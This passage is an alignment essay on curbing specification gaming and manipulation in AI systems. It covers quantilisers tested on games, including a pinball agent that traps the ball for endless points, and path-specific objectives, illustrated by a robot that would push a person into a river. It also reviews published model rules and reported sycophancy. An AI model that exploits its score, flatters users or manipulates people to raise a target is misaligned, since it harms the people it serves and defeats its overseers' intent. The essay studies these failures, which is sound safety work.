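*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) examines a further assumption. The bound counts only harm, but people may know only that ordinary behaviour turns out all right on balance. Suppose half of the people who comfort a mourner do 100 units of unmeasured good and the other half do 100 units of unmeasured harm. The average is zero, so ordinary comforting looks safe. If the harmful half score higher because they get mourners back to work faster, a quantiliser will copy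 only them. Carey proves that only plain imitation has a guarantee, and a quantiliser has none, when the part of people's wishes left out of the score can be arbitrarily good as well as arbitrarily bad.

He also tested quantilisers on three modified computer games, using recordings of human players. In one, an AI playing pinball can run up points forever by trapping the ball between two bumpers. In all three games, the AI that simply maximised its score exploited the scoring and did badly on the true goal, and the quantilisers did better. But they clearly beat plain imitation in only one game and did somewhat worse in the other two. Pinball was the only game where the theory gave any guarantee, but it wasn't the one where they did best. The results suggest that the practical benefit is modest, though these were toy tests and the quantilisers had only samples of human play to learn from.

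Marklund and colleagues show that some limited amount of optimisation is safe, but not how much. A quantiliser improves on this by giving the limit a meaning. Developers may still not accept the limit if it makes their AI perform worse. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) expects that holding an AI back across the board would reduce its performance too much to be worthwhile. It is more favourable to limiting how far ahead the AI is rewarded for planning, and having a person approve each step. An AI trained that way would get no credit for a breeding programme that takes 25 years to produce results. But shame, like clickbait, works quickly, so the AI could still choose it unless the person approving its steps objected.

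### Giving no credit for changing people

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) remove the AI's reason to change people instead of trying to work out which changes are good. They call a part of the world *delicate* if it is easy to harm on purpose and its ideal state is hard to describe. Their examples include people's preferences and political beliefs.

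The AI still chooses the action with the highest score, but the score uses a fictional version of events. Let *Z* stand for the delicate things, such as what people believe and want. To score an action *a*, the AI computes

value(*a*, *Z*₀),

where *Z*₀ is what *Z* would have been if the AI had taken some default action instead. It counts everything the action achieves except what it achieves by changing *Z*.

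In their illustration, a robot wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path is worth 1 and the short path is worth 10, but a person is standing on the short path beside a river. An ordinary maximiser pushes the person into the river and gets 10. The new robot treats the person's position as delicate, so it calculates the value of the short path as if the person were still standing there. Pushing the person gains it nothing, so it takes the long path, even though nobody specified a penalty for pushing people into rivers.

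For the resilience example, suppose sick pay shortens recovery by 10 days because people can rest. A campaign that makes long grief shameful shortens it by 15 days, 14 of which come from the change in people's attitudes. If attitudes count as delicate, the AI gets credit for 10 days from sick pay and 1 from the campaign, so it chooses sick pay. If the list of delicate things also includes who has children with whom, the AI gets no credit for breeding. This is the only one of these methods aimed directly at an AI that improves its score by changing people.

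The AI may still change the delicate things by accident. Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on a simulated recommender system whose users became more interested in whatever it showed them. Users' tastes still drifted, though less than under ordinary training, and there was no meaningful loss of accuracy. Some drift occurred even when the system recommended articles at random. The method is safe only if the delicate things are *stable*, meaning that they don't easily come to harm when nobody is trying to change them. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable because people already hear influences from many directions, but this is less reassuring once one AI supplies most of those influences.

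The robot will also take advantage of a misfortune it didn't cause. If the person falls into the river by accident, the robot uses the short path. Similarly, if a war left people numb, the AI might cut their bereavement leave, since they no longer seemed to need it.

A more basic difficulty is that teaching and medicine change people too. A course that helps widows to sleep and to manage money might shorten recovery by 8 days, entirely through what they learn. If knowledge counts as delicate, the AI gets no credit for the course and has no reason to offer it. Otherwise the AI may teach anything, including that decent people are back at work within a week. And if the objective is resilience itself, rather than days off work, every possible gain is a change in people, so the method leaves the AI with nothing to do. That may be right for an AI that has only guessed that its creator wants resilient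 people, but it is no use to a psychiatrist trying to make patients more resilient.

Farquhar and colleagues call the choice of what counts as delicate a complicated ethical decision. They also admit that, beyond a single step, experiments can't show how much of an effect runs through the delicate part, so the AI has to estimate this in a simulation. For that it would need a good model of how people would have turned out without the AI, and the recovery example suggests this is hard to get once the AI has reached everyone.

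### Rules in place of goals

The goal "make people flourish" is consequentialist in the sense that Marklund and colleagues use, meaning that only results count and more is always better. The rule "don't manipulate people" excludes some actions and doesn't rank the rest. An AI that follows this rule perfectly has nothing further to gain from it, so the rule gives it no score to maximise.

That holds only if the rule covers the AI's own conduct. An AI that aimed to minimise manipulation in the world would again have a target to optimise, and might manipulate one newspaper editor to stop ten others from manipulating their readers.

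OpenAI draws this distinction explicitly in *Our approach to the Model Spec*, which explains the company's published rules for its models. It says that benefiting humanity is "not a goal we want our models to pursue autonomously" and that the models should instead follow instructions within the rules. In the October 2025 version of the *Model Spec*, OpenAI also promises not to allow its models to be used for "undermining human autonomy" or for targeted or large-scale manipulation. OpenAI has since revised the document. The *Model Release Notes* entry for the August 2026 update mentions new material on teenagers and false premises, but no change to that promise.

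Anthropic relies more on judgement. It says in *Claude's new constitution* that firm rules make a model more predictable and easier to test, but that a model can apply them badly in situations nobody foresaw, so the company keeps them for a few high-stakes matters. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the character that Anthropic wants its model Claude to have. It defines manipulation as influencing people through "illegitimate means that bypass their rational agency". Claude may use evidence, demonstrations, sound arguments and accurate appeals to emotion, but never bribery or techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses. Anthropic wants honesty to work almost like an absolute rule, though it isn't one, and applies these honesty principles only to Claude's own assertions, which avoids the newspaper-editor problem.

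Two other passages are relevant to an AI that might have its objective wrong. Anthropic asks Claude to put safety above its own ethical views, because the company worries that its attempt to give Claude good values will fail. It also asks Claude to remember how many people it talks to and to avoid making their views more alike, which few rules for human advisers need to include.

These rules would forbid the shame campaign and the secret treatment of Ines, but Anthropic warns in the constitution's preface that Claude might not always live up to it. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 on whether models obey such rules is indirect. OpenAI already had a published Model Spec in April 2025, when it released the update that made ChatGPT flatter its users. The models that Cheng and colleagues tested often sided with people who had behaved badly, although Anthropic, for one, wants its model to be "diplomatically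 honest rather than dishonestly diplomatic". Sharma and colleagues studied conversations with Claude from the month before Anthropic published the constitution, and found that a few had severe potential to distort a user's view of reality.

None of these findings measures how often models comply. A model can distort somebody's view by mistake, and it can break a rule without leaving a trace in the transcript. The findings also come mostly from models that had no incentive to change the user. A harder test would give a model a number to raise, such as the speed at which its users recover, and count how often it broke its rules to raise it. Trouble seems most likely when a model has both a rule and a strong goal. In the smiling example, the programmers banned interference with facial muscles, and their AI interfered with the brain instead. An AI strongly optimising for quick recovery will look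 for the most effective technique that still counts as legitimate, and the definition of "legitimate" then becomes another proxy.

### Who decides which influence is legitimate

At present developers decide the rules about how their models may influence people. The constitution lists Anthropic staff, "several Claude models" and other contributors as authors, so the models had some part in writing those rules. OpenAI has run pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed its models' behaviour and commented on proposed rules. OpenAI says the studies changed some of the rules but don't yet reflect a broad range of views.

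Adults could largely decide for themselves. Anthropic defines deception partly by whether people would consent if they understood what was happening, which resembles Christman's test for whether a desire is a person's own. An AI could follow that test by explaining the grief treatment to Ines and accepting her answer. Her answer counts only if the AI hasn't already manipulated her, so someone else would need to check how it asked.

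Consent doesn't settle the matter for children. A six-year-old can't judge a lesson about how long to mourn, and every possible lesson, including silence, will shape her. An AI also can't appeal to her rational agency while she is still developing it. Parents and schools make these decisions now, often badly, but other people can argue with them, vote them out or move to another school. An AI that taught every child the same honest, gentle and well-reasoned lesson about grief might break none of the published rules against manipulation, but the children would grow up with no one nearby who had learned anything else.
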